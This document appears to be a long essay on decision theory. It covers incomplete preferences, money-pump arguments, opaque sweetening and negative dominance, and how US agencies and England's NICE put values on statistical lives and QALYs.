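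Values can be added even if the exchange rate between them is not constant. In Guzmán and colleagues' war study, the formula that fitted the average answers added the square roots of the numbers saved, so the rate changed with the numbers. When gambles are involved, adding also requires a person to be indifferent between two coin tosses. One toss gives either the best level of both attributes or the worst level of both. The other gives the best level of one attribute and the worst of the other, with the coin deciding which attribute gets the best. Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom, with γ equal to 1, is a condition of this type for steps in time.

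### What weighted sums miss

The simplest way to compute a single score is to multiply each value by a fixed weight and add the results. Suppose three jobs are rated out of ten for interest and security: (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). No job is rated at least as high as another on both, so none dominates another. If w is the weight on interest and 1 − w the weight on security, the jobs' total scores are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4, respectively.

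| Weight on interest | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| any w | 10w | 10(1 − w) | 4 |

Either w or 1 − w is at least a half, so one of the extreme jobs always scores at least 5, which is more than the balanced job scores. A designer could therefore try every weight and never select the balanced job. But someone who considers every weight from 0.3 to 0.7 acceptable doesn't rank the balanced job above or below either of the others, and could reasonably choose it.

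A single number can still rank the balanced job first. Adding the square roots of the scores gives the balanced job 4 and each extreme job about 3.16. This score still rises with both interest and security, so it never selects a job that is worse in one respect and no better in the other. The designer's mistake would be to assume that a point of interest is worth the same amount of security at every level.

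Evren explains when weighted sums are enough. For the preferences he studies, maximising the functions in the set one by one finds every undominated option if the available options include all mixtures of one another. A coin toss between the two extreme jobs gives an average of 5 for interest and 5 for security, which beats the balanced job (4, 4) at any weight. If the person can toss a coin and cares only about the average, she has no reason to take the balanced job. But the toss would leave her with a job that is either dull or insecure. If she wants some interest and some security for certain, she may well refuse the toss, and averages of the original scores are then the wrong way to compare her options.

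Designers sometimes put a limit on one value instead of giving it a weight. Bowling and colleagues imagine a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose its designer wants the most punctual policy whose average safety margin is not below zero, and considers three policies (with invented figures):

| Policy | Punctuality | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 |
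| Q | 3 | −1 |
| R | 0 | 1 |

She prefers P to Q because Q breaks the limit. Now suppose the taxi follows R half the time. Mixing P with R gives an average punctuality of 0.5 and a margin of 0.5, while mixing Q with R gives 1.5 and 0. Both mixtures respect the limit, so she now prefers the one with Q because it is more punctual. This reversal violates independence, so no expected score can represent her goal, even though she can rank every policy. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) works out exactly when a Markov reward can stand in for a goal with several objectives. When it cannot, the designer has to keep the limit separate from the score or accept a weight that will sometimes trade safety for punctuality.

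## Whether gaps expose a person to bad trades

A range of exchange rates can describe a traveller's gap exactly, but some philosophers think a rational person would not have the gap, because it would let other people take her money. Their argument uses a money pump, a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what she could have kept for free. The usual example is a person with circular preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She pays a little for each swap around the circle and ends up with the item she started with and less money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, builds a pump against preferential gaps as part of a defence of expected utility theory.

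### Swapping a ticket twice

Suppose the traveller with a range of $30 to $50 an hour holds a ticket for journey A. A clerk offers to exchange it for the slower journey B and refund the $10 difference. She has no preference between A and B, so she may accept. The clerk then offers to change the ticket back for $11. This would leave her with A−, a worse version of A in which the same journey costs $21. The table also includes two options needed later for Gustafsson's argument.

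| Option | Fare | Full cost at $30 an hour | Full cost at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20 | $35.00 | $45.00 |
| A− | $21 | $36.00 | $46.00 |
| A−− | $22 | $37.00 | $47.00 |
| B | $10 | $32.50 | $47.50 |
| B− | $11 | $33.50 | $48.50 |

B is cheaper than A− at one end of her range and more expensive at the other, so she again has no preference and may accept. If she does, she has her original journey and a dollar less. The clerk can then repeat the trades, because the gap depends only on the difference between the fares.

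A traveller who values her time at exactly $40 an hour is safe from the pump. She is indifferent between A and B, so she might trade A for B, but she would refuse to trade B for A− because A− has a full cost of $41 and B only $40. The pump works on a traveller with a gap because a small change in price still leaves her without a preference between the two options.

Even so, the traveller with the gap is permitted, but not required, to lose the dollar. She can also keep B, and then the clerk has only swapped one ticket for another. Gustafsson calls a pump like this "non-forcing" and concedes that it is an implausible way to exploit anyone. Circular preferences are more dangerous, because in a well-designed pump the victim's preferences can require her to accept a losing trade. Gustafsson needs further principles to show that gaps are irrational too.

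### From a possible loss to a certain one

He starts from the principle that knowingly paying for something one could have kept for free is irrational. Making both exchanges is therefore irrational if the traveller knew about both offers in advance. He also assumes that an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice, unless the person's beliefs or preferences were already irrational.

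To find the irrational choice, Gustafsson uses a principle called decision-tree separability, which *Money-Pump Arguments* defines as the claim that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the person can still reach from there. When the clerk makes the second offer, the traveller can no longer get A at $20. She can choose only between B and A−, and she prefers neither to the other, so taking A− cannot be irrational. The irrational choice must therefore be the first exchange. Gustafsson adds that the rationality of a choice cannot depend on what the person does afterwards, so the first exchange was irrational even if she goes on to keep B.

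The result is a rule of precaution. A person should not give up an option if this leads to a choice between a worse version of it and something she does not prefer to that worse version. A traveller who follows the rule keeps A and is safe from the clerk's two offers. But the same rule lets Gustafsson design a pump that is certain to take her money. Suppose she holds A and knows that the clerk will offer her A−, then A−−, then B, then B−. The series ends as soon as she accepts an offer, and if she refuses all four she keeps A. She reasons backwards from the last offer:

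1. At the fourth offer she would prefer neither A nor B−, so she might take either.
2. At the third offer, refusing could leave her with B−, which is worse than B, and could not lead to anything she prefers to B. Precaution tells her to take B.
3. At the second offer, she is therefore choosing between A−− and B. She prefers neither, so she might take either.
4. At the first offer, refusing could leave her with A−−, which is worse than A−, and could not lead to anything she prefers to A−. Precaution tells her to take A−.

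She pays a dollar for a ticket she already had. A traveller who considered only the current offer would have refused it immediately, because A− is worse than A.

It is strange that precaution costs her money when she could refuse four times. If she knows that she keeps what she has whenever she lacks a preference, she has no reason to fear the fourth offer. Gustafsson replies that her confidence makes no difference, because he assumes nothing in his derivation about what she expects to do. Her habit would protect her only if breaking it were irrational, and separability implies that breaking it is not irrational. This reply is correct, but it means that the case for completeness depends almost entirely on separability.

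The argument also does not require anyone to meet such a clerk. Gustafsson holds that whether a person's preferences are rational should not depend on luck, so one possible situation of this kind is enough to show that they are irrational. A designer can therefore learn little from the argument about how much gaps harm people in practice.

### Refusing what is worse than an earlier option

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) disputes the common claim that theorems prove anyone who does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, meaning one that is worse than another in some respect she cares about and better in none. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem cannot prove this, because it assumes completeness and so does not apply to people with gaps in their preferences. Only money-pump arguments could show that such people are liable to choose dominated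 strategies, and those arguments need assumptions that a person with gaps can reject.

Thornley proposes that such a person should never take an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Under this policy, the traveller who exchanged A for B refuses A−, because it is worse than the A she gave up. The policy also protects her in the series of four offers. By the last offer she has turned down B, so she refuses B− and keeps A. She can foresee this at the first offer, so she has no reason to accept A−.

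In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves that a rule of this type works in general. Petersen calls a person unexploitable if her preferences never compel her to accept a sure loss, and "opportunistic" if she never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when her preferences would allow it. People whose preferences contain no cycles are already unexploitable when they know what each choice leads to, even if they never look ahead. To make them opportunistic as well, Petersen has them consider the plans still open to them and reject any plan that was worse than another when both were available. The result also holds when outcomes are uncertain. The rule only decides between options that a person does not rank, so it never makes her act against a preference.

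### Whether the past can give a reason

Resolute choice means sticking to a plan that one would not choose afresh. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions and rejects them all. In the strongest version, a person follows her plan even when she now prefers to drop it, which he considers irrational. Thornley's policy is much milder. In an online exchange with Thornley, Gustafsson identified it with what he calls the conservative approach, in which a person keeps to her plan unless she prefers to deviate. He objects that the traveller has no reason to rule out A− at the second offer, because no available option is better and the chance to have A for $20 is a sunk cost.

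The comparison with sunk costs is weaker than it sounds. People go wrong about sunk costs when past spending leads them to take an option they would otherwise reject, such as sitting through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. The traveller who keeps B does not give up anything she prefers to B. But Gustafsson needs only the claim that taking A− at that point would not be irrational. Thornley's policy therefore blocks the argument only if rationality requires her to follow it. If the policy were merely a sensible habit, she could still rationally take A−, and the reasoning about precaution would apply again.

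*Money-Pump Arguments* also discusses Rabinowicz's suggestion that the two exchanges may be irrational together although neither is irrational alone. The first makes sense if the traveller's time is worth less than $40 an hour, and the second if it is worth more than $44. Her range includes rates that justify each exchange, but no single rate justifies both. Gustafsson answers that a ban on the pair is useless if it never forbids a particular choice. If it does forbid one, that must be the second exchange, and the traveller is then letting her earlier choice affect what she may do now, so the suggestion again depends on whether separability holds.

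Gustafsson also told Thornley that the wish to avoid money pumps cannot by itself justify the policy, since a complete ranking avoids them too. That is true, but if the policy also avoids them, the same wish cannot by itself show that a person needs a complete ranking, and Gustafsson claims that rationality requires one. Separability is attractive for someone with complete preferences, because her ranking of the remaining options always tells her which choices are acceptable. When a person's preferences don't settle which option to choose, it is not obvious that her earlier choices must be irrelevant. The argument is valid, but it should not persuade anyone who doubts separability.

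Doubts about completeness extend to the other axioms, because Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity and continuity both assume completeness. Gustafsson had already concluded in his 2016 paper *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the argument for transitivity fails if preferences may be incomplete. The argument succeeds if preferences are complete and merely indeterminate, as philosophers who explain hard choices by vagueness would describe them.

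### Commitment after a choice

Larger choices seem to constrain later ones. Suppose the young musician chooses law over a career as a clarinetist, and a year later an orchestra offers her that career at a slightly lower salary. Most people would think it odd if she switched even though her preferences hadn't changed. Broome, whom Gustafsson follows here, thinks it is irrational to give up an option and then take a worse version of it. But he also denies that adopting a plan is itself a reason to stick to it, which makes it hard to say what would be wrong with accepting the orchestra's offer.

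Chang's work on commitment suggests an answer. She holds that when two options are on a par, a person can put her will behind one of them and so give herself a new reason for it. A musician who has committed herself to the law now has more reason to be a lawyer than she had before, and may well prefer it. If she does, the gap in her preferences has closed and the money pump stops.

Gustafsson argues generally that if people have to change their preferences to escape a money pump, their original preferences still seem irrational. This is a fair reply to the case of someone who changes her preferences to avoid being exploited by a clerk. It is less convincing when someone grows attached to the law because she chose it, with no thought of being exploited. But commitment does not help with small choices. Few people commit themselves in this way to a 45-minute journey across town, so the traveller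 still needs Thornley's policy.

### Whether the policy fills the gap

Once the traveller has exchanged A for B, she refuses to switch back if A now costs a dollar more, though she might switch back at the original fare. A traveller who is indifferent between A and B because her time is worth exactly $40 an hour would do the same, so an observer who saw only these choices could not tell the two apart. But before either has turned anything down, taking a dollar off B would lead the indifferent traveller to choose B, while it would not decide the choice for the traveller with a preference gap.

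John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, argued in the discussion below Petersen's article that the rule fills all the gaps at the start, because a person picks one plan and from then on behaves as if she had complete preferences that favoured it. Petersen replied that picking a plan does not create a preference for it. Someone who may take either A or B and picks B could pick A if she faced the same choice again. Petersen, who was defending a proposal for AI systems with deliberate gaps, cared that several plans were acceptable at the outset, while Wentworth cared about how the system would behave afterwards.

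Petersen also proved a limit on how far unexpected offers can narrow a person's choices. Suppose a person's options fall into groups, so that she can rank any two options in the same group but no two from different groups. However many offers she receives, she can always choose freely among at least as many options as there are groups. The four careers with and without a raise fit this description, and she remains free to choose between the best clarinet career and the best legal one. But the condition fails whenever a menu contains something worse than two options that the person cannot rank, which must be very common. The traveller, for example, cannot rank journeys A and B but ranks the slow and expensive journey C below both.

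Repeated choices can close much of a gap. Suppose B is $2 cheaper than usual on Monday and A is $2 cheaper than usual on Tuesday, and the traveller cares only about her total fare and total time over the two days. Neither discount is large enough to give her a preference, so if she considers each day separately, she is free to choose either option.

| Monday | Tuesday | Total fare | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
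| A for $20 | B for $10 | $30 | 75 minutes |
| B for $8 | A for $18 | $26 | 75 minutes |
| A for $20 | A for $18 | $38 | 60 minutes |
| B for $8 | B for $10 | $18 | 90 minutes |

Taking A on Monday and B on Tuesday costs $4 more than doing the reverse and takes just as long. If she has already taken A on Monday, she can avoid wasting the $4 only by taking A again on Tuesday. Her choices then fit only a rate of $48 an hour or more, which narrows her range from $30 to $50 down to $48 to $50. If she had taken B on Monday, she could still have taken either journey on Tuesday without waste.

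Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing how to choose*, reach a similar conclusion about people who have a range of probabilities instead of a range of rates. On one theory, such a person may choose any act that is best according to some probability function in her set. Pettigrew and colleagues ask which ways of picking among these acts the theory itself permits when she does not yet know which decisions she will face. Under certain conditions, it permits only picking as if she had settled on a single probability function and used it throughout, rather than switching between functions or tossing a coin. These results concern uncertain beliefs, so they do not prove that gaps between values work the same way, but the example of the two days of travel suggests that they sometimes do.

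### What follows for a single score

If Gustafsson is right, a rational traveller has a complete ranking, but the argument does not determine which one. Rates of $35 and $45 an hour protect her from the clerk equally well, so a booking company could not cite the money pump as a reason to use $45. The argument would also show only that gaps in real travellers' preferences are mistakes, not that the gaps don't exist, so a designer who wrote a score for these travellers would still be correcting their preferences rather than recording them. However, Gustafsson requires only that a person would arrive at a ranking if she compared two options, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum.

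If Thornley and Petersen are right, a person with gaps can avoid every sure loss, so a designer cannot claim that filling the gaps protects her. A score still has a practical advantage, because it avoids these losses without any record of what the person turned down. A system that values the traveller's time at $40 an hour takes B on Monday and A on Tuesday, and spends $26. A system that respects her full range has to store Monday's choice and apply it on Tuesday, and do the same for every later trip. Most travellers would probably accept the fixed rate, since the freedom they would give up is worth only a couple of dollars. Record-keeping is less of a burden for the musician, who has only one earlier choice to keep track of and is unlikely to forget it.

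## Choosing between gambles when outcomes are unranked

The clerk's offers had known results, but an agent that maximises an expected score mostly chooses between gambles. *Take the sugar* (Caspar Hare, 2010) describes a case in which two sensible rules for choosing between gambles conflict when a person has a gap in her preferences.

*Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (Doody 2019) presents the case with holidays. Someone has no preference between a skiing holiday and a beach holiday, and adding a dollar to either one does not give her a preference. A coin toss has already decided which of two closed boxes contains a voucher for the skiing holiday and which contains one for the beach holiday. The larger box also contains a dollar.

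| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger box | skiing and $1 | beach and $1 |
| Regular box | beach | skiing |

Both boxes give her an even chance of each holiday, and one also contains a dollar, so it seems she ought to take that one. But if the coin landed heads, she is choosing between skiing with a dollar and the beach, and if it landed tails, between the beach with a dollar and skiing. She has no preference in either case, so she knows that she does not prefer the contents of the box with the dollar to those of the other. Philosophers call this opaque sweetening, because she cannot see which holiday the dollar comes with.

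Hare cautiously favours taking the larger box. If a set of utility functions represents her preferences, every function u in the set agrees:

expected utility of the larger box − expected utility of the regular box = ½[u(skiing and $1) − u(skiing)] + ½[u(beach and $1) − u(beach)]

Both brackets are positive, because she prefers each holiday with the dollar to the same holiday without it. Suppose one function assigns 10 to skiing and 0 to the beach, another assigns 0 to skiing and 10 to the beach, and both add 1 for the dollar. Under either function, the larger box has an expected utility of 6 and the regular box has 5.

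### Arguments for allowing either box

Perhaps she may defer to the preferences she would have if she knew how the coin had landed. She would then have no preference for the larger box, so she need not have one now. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reply that people should not always adopt the attitudes they would have if they knew the outcome. Suppose one ticket gives skiing and a dollar on heads and only skiing on tails, while another reverses these prizes. She should be indifferent between the tickets before she knows the result, even though she is certain to prefer one of them afterward.

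Miriam Schoenfield objected in 2014 that forbidding the regular box imposes "requirements that transcend what we actually care about: the achievement of value". She accused people who forbid it of making a fetish of expected value. Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, defends the larger box without using expected values. One gamble stochastically dominates another if we can pair equal chances of their prizes so that each prize in the first is at least as preferable as its partner, and at least one is preferred to its partner. Here, skiing plus a dollar pairs with skiing, and the beach plus a dollar pairs with the beach. Bader argues that people should prefer stochastically dominant gambles even when they cannot rank all the prizes.

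Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield argued by analogy with ordinary dominance that a person may take either box. If an option is at least as good as every other whatever happens, she may take it, so they thought she may also take an option that is no worse than any other whatever happens. Doody finds the analogy weak because two options that are equally good in every case are interchangeable for the purposes of the choice, unlike two options that the person cannot rank in any case.

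But Doody has another objection to requiring the larger box. Suppose a spinner with three equal sections replaces the coin. The first two sections work like heads and tails. On the third, the larger box holds skiing and the regular box holds skiing with 50 cents. The regular box now never gives a worse outcome and sometimes gives a better one, which Doody considers a compelling reason to allow choosing it. Yet every utility function still ranks the larger box higher, because its extra dollar with skiing outweighs the 50 cents, and it also has a dollar with the beach.

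Francis and Gustafsson answer that if this were a good reason for allowing an option, it would also be a reason to prefer it, and such preferences can run in a circle. They give three gambles that depend on three equally likely states:

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | skiing and $1 | beach | skiing |
| G₂ | skiing | skiing and $1 | beach |
| G₃ | beach | skiing | skiing and $1 |

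G₁ does better than G₂ in state 1 and is unranked against it in the others. In the same way, G₂ does better than G₃ in state 2, and G₃ does better than G₁ in state 3. All three gambles offer the same chances of the same prizes, so it would be strange to prefer one to another. Doody can avoid this circle of preferences by defending only a permission, but then has to explain why the reason is never strong enough to support a preference.

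Views that permit the regular box can also permit much worse choices. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, imagines Mira, who collects marbles and matchsticks and has preference gaps over many trades between them. She is offered a coin toss that wins her 100 matchsticks on heads and loses her one on tails, without affecting her marbles. On the best-developed theory that permits the regular box, which Hare presented and rejected, Mira may evaluate each result with a different utility function. If any positive weights are acceptable to her, she can give matchsticks a weight of 0.001 on heads and 0.999 on tails. The toss then scores ½ × 0.1 − ½ × 0.999, or about −0.45, so she may refuse it, which is very odd for someone who values each matchstick equally and does not mind risk.

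### Why the order of the prizes should not matter

Hare argues for the larger box by imagining its contents swapped. If it held the beach holiday and a dollar on heads, and the skiing holiday and a dollar on tails, it would be better than the regular box however the coin landed. The swap does not change her chances of getting either holiday, so she should take the original larger box too. The argument assumes that she does not care which holiday goes with heads.

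Francis and Gustafsson defend that assumption by adding an outcome that is worse than either holiday in every respect, such as spending the week ill at home. She can rank this outcome against both holidays, so the usual reasoning about chances should apply. She should not care whether skiing or illness goes with heads, or whether the beach or illness does. Now consider four gambles on three equally likely states:

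| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | skiing | beach | ill |
| H₂ | ill | beach | skiing |
| H₃ | beach | ill | skiing |
| H₄ | beach | skiing | ill |

Each row differs from the one above only by swapping illness with one of the holidays, so she should be indifferent between neighbouring rows and, by transitivity, between H₁ and H₄. H₁ and H₄ have the same result in state 3, so she can ignore that state. The only remaining difference is a swap between skiing and the beach, so she should be indifferent to that swap too.

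The proof relies on transitivity and on the sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two gambles should not depend on states where they have the same result. Someone could reject the sure-thing principle, but the case for the larger box is strong because few people would do so to defend leaving a dollar behind.

### A gamble preferred when neither prize is

In Hare's case, taking the larger box satisfies negative dominance, the rule that one gamble can be preferred to another only if some possible outcome of the first is preferred to some possible outcome of the second. The larger box might contain skiing and a dollar, the regular box might contain skiing alone, and the person prefers skiing and a dollar. In other cases, preferences based on sets of utility functions can violate the rule.

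Suppose the traveller whose time is worth $30 to $50 an hour (the figures are invented) can buy either a fixed ticket or a mystery ticket. A coin toss decides which journey the mystery ticket gives her.

| Ticket | Fare | Time | Full cost at $30 an hour | Full cost at $50 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $20 | 45 minutes | $42.50 | $57.50 |
| Mystery, heads | $29 | 30 minutes | $44.00 | $54.00 |
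| Mystery, tails | $9 | 60 minutes | $39.00 | $59.00 |
| Mystery, average | $19 | 45 minutes | $41.50 | $56.50 |

She does not prefer either of the mystery ticket's possible journeys to the fixed one, because each costs less than the fixed journey at one end of her range of rates and more at the other. But the mystery ticket costs a dollar less on average at every rate, so it scores higher on every function in her set.

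Lederman explains why this is disturbing. If someone offered the traveller all three journeys, she would have no preference among them. If the seller then replaced two of them with a coin toss between them, she would have to prefer the toss to the remaining journey, although she has no liking for coin tosses and will end up with only one of the journeys.

Lederman shows that the conflict also follows from weaker premises, so it does not arise only because averages ignore how fares and times go together. Mira values each extra marble or matchstick as much as the last, and risk does not bother her. But she has a gap between keeping what she has and each of two trades: giving up two marbles for four matchsticks, and giving up two matchsticks for four marbles. Each outcome can be written as (change in matchsticks, change in marbles), so keeping what she has is (0, 0).

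1. An even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0) changes only her matchsticks and averages zero, so she is indifferent between it and (0, 0). The same is true of an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
2. By the independence axiom, she is also indifferent between (0, 0) and an equal mix of those two gambles, which is a four-sided die that gives (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) or (0, −4).
3. Improve the die by changing (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). Each change adds four objects and takes nothing away, so she prefers the improved die to (0, 0).
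4. Two of the improved die's results, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), differ only in matchsticks. An even chance of these is worth their average, (−2, 4). Likewise, an even chance of (4, 0) and (4, −4) is worth (4, −2).
5. By independence, the improved die is therefore worth the same to her as an even chance of (−2, 4) and (4, −2). She must prefer that coin toss to (0, 0), although she prefers neither of its prizes to (0, 0).

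The argument takes averages only where a single kind of object varies. Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that even these averages are unnecessary, so the conflict remains if each extra marble matters less than the last, or if Mira would trade one matchstick for a hundred marbles. The proof does require enough options for there to be gaps for trades in both directions, but someone who cannot settle an exchange rate will usually have these gaps.

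### A conflict with what is better for everyone

Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) argue in *Share the Sugar* that negative dominance conflicts with a principle about people's interests. Their proof uses the lives of an artist and a banker, but it works equally well with Raz's example of careers in clarinet and law, which remain unranked after a small raise. In this version, a coin toss decides the careers of two people, Ann and Ben.

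| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | Ann: clarinet; Ben: law | Ann: law; Ben: clarinet |
| Lottery 2 | Ann: clarinet with raise; Ben: clarinet | Ann: law; Ben: law |

Without the raise, each outcome of lottery 2 differs from each outcome of lottery 1 in just one person's career. Since neither career is better for that person, neither outcome seems better overall. A small enough raise should not change this. So no outcome of lottery 2 is better than any outcome of lottery 1, and by negative dominance lottery 2 is not better than lottery 1.

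But lottery 1 gives each of them an even chance of the clarinet and the law. Lottery 2 gives them the same chances, except that Ann also gets a raise if she gets the clarinet. Tarsney and colleagues use a weak form of the Pareto principle, under which a lottery is better overall if it gives some people stochastically dominant prospects and everyone else equally good ones. Lottery 2 is therefore better, which is a contradiction.

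Tarsney and colleagues argue that comparing outcomes person by person leads to circular rankings. This is their reply to the objection that lottery 2's heads outcome is better than lottery 1's because Ann gets a raise and Ben's new career is no worse for him. They conclude that anyone who accepts both principles has strong reason to reject gaps. The revised version, *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, applies the result to rankings of how good lives are for people, and to many moral rankings of outcomes and lotteries.

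### What a defender of gaps can give up

Avoiding the problem by denying that small raises leave careers unranked would undermine the small-improvement argument, which relies on that claim. Rejecting the weak Pareto principle is easier to justify. Someone who cares about equality may prefer a lottery that gives everyone the same result to one that gives each person a slightly better chance but leaves one of them far behind. In this example, though, lottery 2 is the one that treats Ann and Ben almost alike. Someone who rejects the principle could also say that people benefit only from the lives they actually have, not from their chances. Tarsney and colleagues point out that these doubts about the principle have no obvious connection with gaps in the ranking.

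A defender can answer Lederman's proof by rejecting independence. Lederman constructs a consistent theory without independence, in which a gamble is worth its average value if the person can rank all its prizes against each other. The theory keeps stochastic dominance, so it still recommends the larger box. But Mira could then be indifferent to a toss for matchsticks and to a toss for marbles, yet not to a die roll that combines them. Lederman says the usual reason for violating independence, concern about the worst possible outcome, does not seem to explain this. Rejecting independence also does not help with Ann and Ben, because the proof about them does not use it.

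Rejecting negative dominance blocks both proofs, and Tarsney and colleagues consider it the most natural choice for someone who thinks the ranking of outcomes has gaps. But anyone who rejects it must also reject the views on which a person may take either of Hare's boxes, because those views imply negative dominance. They must also explain how one gamble can be better than another when none of its prizes is better than any of the other's.

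The mystery ticket suggests an explanation. The 60-minute journey beats the fixed one if the traveller's time is worth less than $44 an hour, and the 30-minute journey beats it if her time is worth more than $36. So at every rate in her range, at least one mystery journey is better than the fixed one, but which one depends on the rate. Tarsney and colleagues suggest replacing negative dominance with a weaker rule, under which one gamble can be better than another only if, on every acceptable way of filling the gaps in the preferences, at least one of its outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. Ann and Ben's lottery 2 satisfies this rule, because its heads outcome beats both outcomes of lottery 1 if the clarinet is at least as good as the law, and its tails outcome does if the law is better.

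This explanation suits people who think that hard comparisons are vague. Someone who thinks that the careers are truly incomparable may not accept that the acceptable completions matter. Francis and Gustafsson offer an explanation that does not depend on vagueness. The traveller cares about money and time, and on average the mystery ticket saves her a dollar and takes no more time. Negative dominance leaves this out because it depends only on whether she prefers one whole outcome to another. Their explanation is convincing for fares and minutes but harder to apply to careers, where nobody can say how much fulfilment a coin toss provides on average. The case of Ann and Ben needs no such average, because their chances of each career stay the same.

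These proofs therefore do not show that a complete ranking is required. Tarsney and colleagues also acknowledge that it seems backwards to use principles about lotteries to settle whether an artist's life is comparable with a banker's. Their two main principles can conflict when there are infinitely many possible outcomes and populations are unlimited, even if the ranking of outcomes is complete, so at least one of the principles probably has exceptions.

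### Scores for gambles

Like the money pump, the proofs would not show which ranking is right even if they succeeded. A person can satisfy all the premises whether they rank the clarinet or the law higher.

But a designer can sometimes score a gamble safely without knowing how to rank its outcomes. The mystery ticket scores higher than the fixed ticket at every hourly value of the traveller's time within her range. If the mystery ticket gave her the 30-minute journey 90% of the time, however, its average fare would be $27 and its average time 33 minutes, so it would score higher only if her time were valued at more than $35 an hour. The fixed ticket would score higher at $32 and the mystery ticket at $40, although the traveller has no preference between them.

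## How public bodies set exchange rates between values

A designer who scores journeys for one traveller can at least ask her what her time is worth, but governments have to trade money against safety and health for millions of people who would give different answers. US agencies and England's health service publish some of the rates they use, so we can see where the numbers come from and who can challenge them.

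### The value of a statistical life

US agencies price safety by finding out what people pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,200 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $12 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call the $12 million the value of a statistical life.

The $12 million rate applies only to small risks, which people do trade for money. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, give the examples of choosing a safer occupation or paying more for a safer car. Economists also use surveys to estimate this rate. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stresses that the rate is not what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. It also doesn't imply that anyone would accept $12 million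 to die.

*HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) bases the Department of Health and Human Services' value of a statistical life on a review that put it between $4.2 million and $13.7 million in 2013. The department takes the midpoint, $9.0 million, and updates it for inflation and rising real incomes, which gives $14.1 million for 2026, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high estimate of $21.5 million. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now puts the value at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

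Consider an invented safety rule that costs $100 million and prevents eight deaths:

| HHS estimate | Value of a statistical life | Benefit of the rule | Benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $6.6 million | $52.8 million | −$47.2 million |
| Central | $14.1 million | $112.8 million | $12.8 million |
| High | $21.5 million | $172.0 million | $72.0 million |

The rule passes at the central estimate and fails at the low one. If the rule cost $40 million, it would pass at all three estimates. The range therefore works like the traveller's range of $30 to $50 an hour, although it reflects uncertainty in the research rather than incomplete preferences.

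Companies and members of the public can comment on the figures, and courts can strike down rules that rest on bad arithmetic. The Consumer Product Safety Commission faced both pressures over its 2024 guidance, which set the value for children at twice the adult value for use in sensitivity analysis, a check on how much a result depends on its assumptions. The Commission withdrew the guidance in February 2026. In its Federal Register notice (2026), it said that the doubling rested on four surveys of unrepresentative groups, including parents in Milan and Orlando, and that a person's value would halve on their eighteenth birthday. It also mentioned the risk of losing in court and the appearance of inflating benefits to justify regulation.

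### An agency that stopped pricing health

In January 2026 the EPA went further, announcing in its analysis of a rule on gas turbines that it would stop putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. According to the EPA (2026), its earlier estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision", partly because they applied one national average value to each ton of pollution, wherever it was emitted. The agency will still count the tons of pollution. According to ABC News' *What to know about the new EPA rule on air pollution* (2026), the agency denies that leaving out the dollar value means it does not value health.

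The turbine analysis still gives a dollar estimate of companies' savings, between $34 million and $87 million over eight years after subtracting their new costs, but describes the effects on health only in words. Omitting a dollar value for health probably made little difference to this rule, since the EPA expected it to cut nitrogen oxide emissions by at most 296 tons in 2032. It could matter far more for other rules. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated in November 2026 that the extra air pollution from repealing standards for cars and power plants would add about $780 billion to the benefits lost.

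Hubbell and Krupnick reply that the EPA had reported ranges and sensitivity analyses for decades, and that estimates of companies' costs are uncertain too. If nobody puts a dollar value on the deaths, they argue, nobody can compare them with the costs, and the rules will tend to be too weak. The Salata Institute's *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution* adds that a range of $500 million to $1 billion is more useful than no figure. These replies are convincing, because officials who compare dollar totals will in practice count a death with no dollar value as zero. The EPA's complaint about single averages is fair, but it is a reason to publish a wider range.

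### England's price for a year of health

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which medicines the health service in England should fund. It measures their benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of perfect health or its equivalent, such as two years at half that quality. Researchers work out how much each state of health should count by asking thousands of members of the public to judge how good or bad it would be.

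Suppose a new drug costs £14,000 more than current treatment and adds half a quality-adjusted life year (QALY). It costs an extra £28,000 per QALY. For years, NICE generally considered a medicine good value if it cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. The government has raised that range to £25,000 to £35,000, which now applies to new medicines and those already under appraisal (NICE, 2025). NICE recommends about 70 treatments a year, or 91% of those it evaluates, and expects the increase to add three to five.

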